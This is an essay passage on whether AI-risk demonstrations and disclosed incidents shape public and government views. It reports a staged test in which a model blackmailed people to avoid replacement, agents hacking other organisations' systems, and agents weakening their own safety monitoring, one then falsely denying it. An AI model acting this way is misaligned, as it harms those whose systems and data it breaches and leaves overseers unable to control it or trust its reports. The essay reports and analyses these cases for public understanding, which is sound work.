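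Campaigners also cite opinion polls to argue that extinction warnings have failed, but the figures conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. One of their sources is a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. Others credit the same foundation with finding that this concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The foundation did a single round of interviews, in June 2025, so the fall must come from a comparison with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or different people. Neither figure is a safe basis for judging the warnings' effect until somebody compares the polls' wording.

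These studies tested arguments and stories, and none randomly assigned people to see an AI miscount letters or attempt blackmail. The closest evidence on demonstrations comes from the experiments on trust, such as the one in which unreasonable answers put parents off a chatbot, but these measured whether people would use a system, not whether they thought AI was dangerous. A test of the blackmail demonstration would need at least two groups, one that heard only the story and another that also learned how the researchers had set it up. It could then compare how worried each group became, how human they thought the AI was, and how often they relied on it afterwards.

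Existing surveys could supply some of the questions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked 960 Americans about scenarios based on real AI failures, and they identified a wide range of risks. The results also suggest that people can be good at using AI but know little about the harmful ways companies may develop it. Frequent users may therefore have as much to learn from a demonstration as people who have never tried a chatbot.

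### When the incidents are real

In 2026, people who wanted to warn about AI could cite real incidents instead of relying on invented companies. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent acted on its own to hack a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". Four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data, followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. By then the company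 had published 19 cases.

Nobody can object that researchers scripted the outcomes of these incidents. The delays also provide evidence about companies, which the blackmail test couldn't. Someone who expects developers to notice dangerous behaviour in time has more reason to reconsider after a critical incident that took months to come to light than after any number of staged threats.

In other ways the incidents are harder to interpret than a test. Anthropic could run its scenario 100 times, then remove both the threat to the model and the conflict of goals and see the misconduct stop. A real break-in happens once, in circumstances nobody controlled. Nineteen cases could be a lot or few, depending on how many tasks the agents carried out. The agents' motives are no clearer than in the laboratory. Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions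 as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The incidents support the broader warning in Anthropic's report that companies should be cautious about giving agents sensitive access with little human oversight. They don't confirm the result of the blackmail test in particular, because breaking into another organisation's computers is a different behaviour from threatening someone to avoid being replaced.

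Governments have responded to the real cases. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the government heard about it only in September. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tighter rules. In December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. These responses are some evidence against Alexander's picture of an indifferent world, although officials may be reacting more to a data breach than to the idea of a machine with its own goals. It is also unclear whether the earlier demonstrations had prepared them to take the incidents seriously.

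Warnings from AI companies also raise doubts about the companies' motives. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic of amplifying fears about AI to steer regulation towards its own interests. Such a motive doesn't make a test result false, and Anthropic released its methods so that others could repeat the blackmail test. But people who can't repeat it have some reason to discount a company's account of its own product. OpenAI's disclosures are harder to dismiss as marketing because they invite investigations, though the company still decides how to describe what happened.

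### Presenting a demonstration fairly

A demonstration meant to warn people about AI should suit the warning. A letter-counting error fits a talk about checking an AI's work. In a talk about dangerous capability, the speaker could show the error next to a difficult task the same system does well, so that the audience sees uneven ability rather than stupidity. For a talk about whether companies can control their agents, a disclosed incident is better evidence than a spelling mistake or a staged threat.

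A fair account of a staged test includes its circumstances. In the blackmail test, researchers invented a company and ruled out the alternatives to blackmail. A model released in May 2025 then wrote a blackmail message in 96 percent of runs, but Claude models released since October 2025 had scored zero by May 2026. This account is less dramatic than one of an AI fighting for its life, but it still describes software that sent a threat nobody had asked for.

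Speakers can also avoid saying that the model panicked or wanted to live, since nobody knows whether it did. This may not achieve much by itself, because Hou and colleagues found that removing such language from articles about AI made little or no difference to readers' views. The plot of the blackmail story probably encourages people to imagine a mind more than any single verb does. A harmless version of the same conflict, like the one about desserts, would help an audience see how much of the effect comes from the plot.

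With knowledgeable audiences, it may help to describe the set-up first and ask people to write down what they think the system will do. Anyone who predicts wrongly will then find it harder to call the result obvious. Those who predict the behaviour correctly can fairly say they have learned nothing new, and the speaker can instead ask whether they expect companies to catch it in time.
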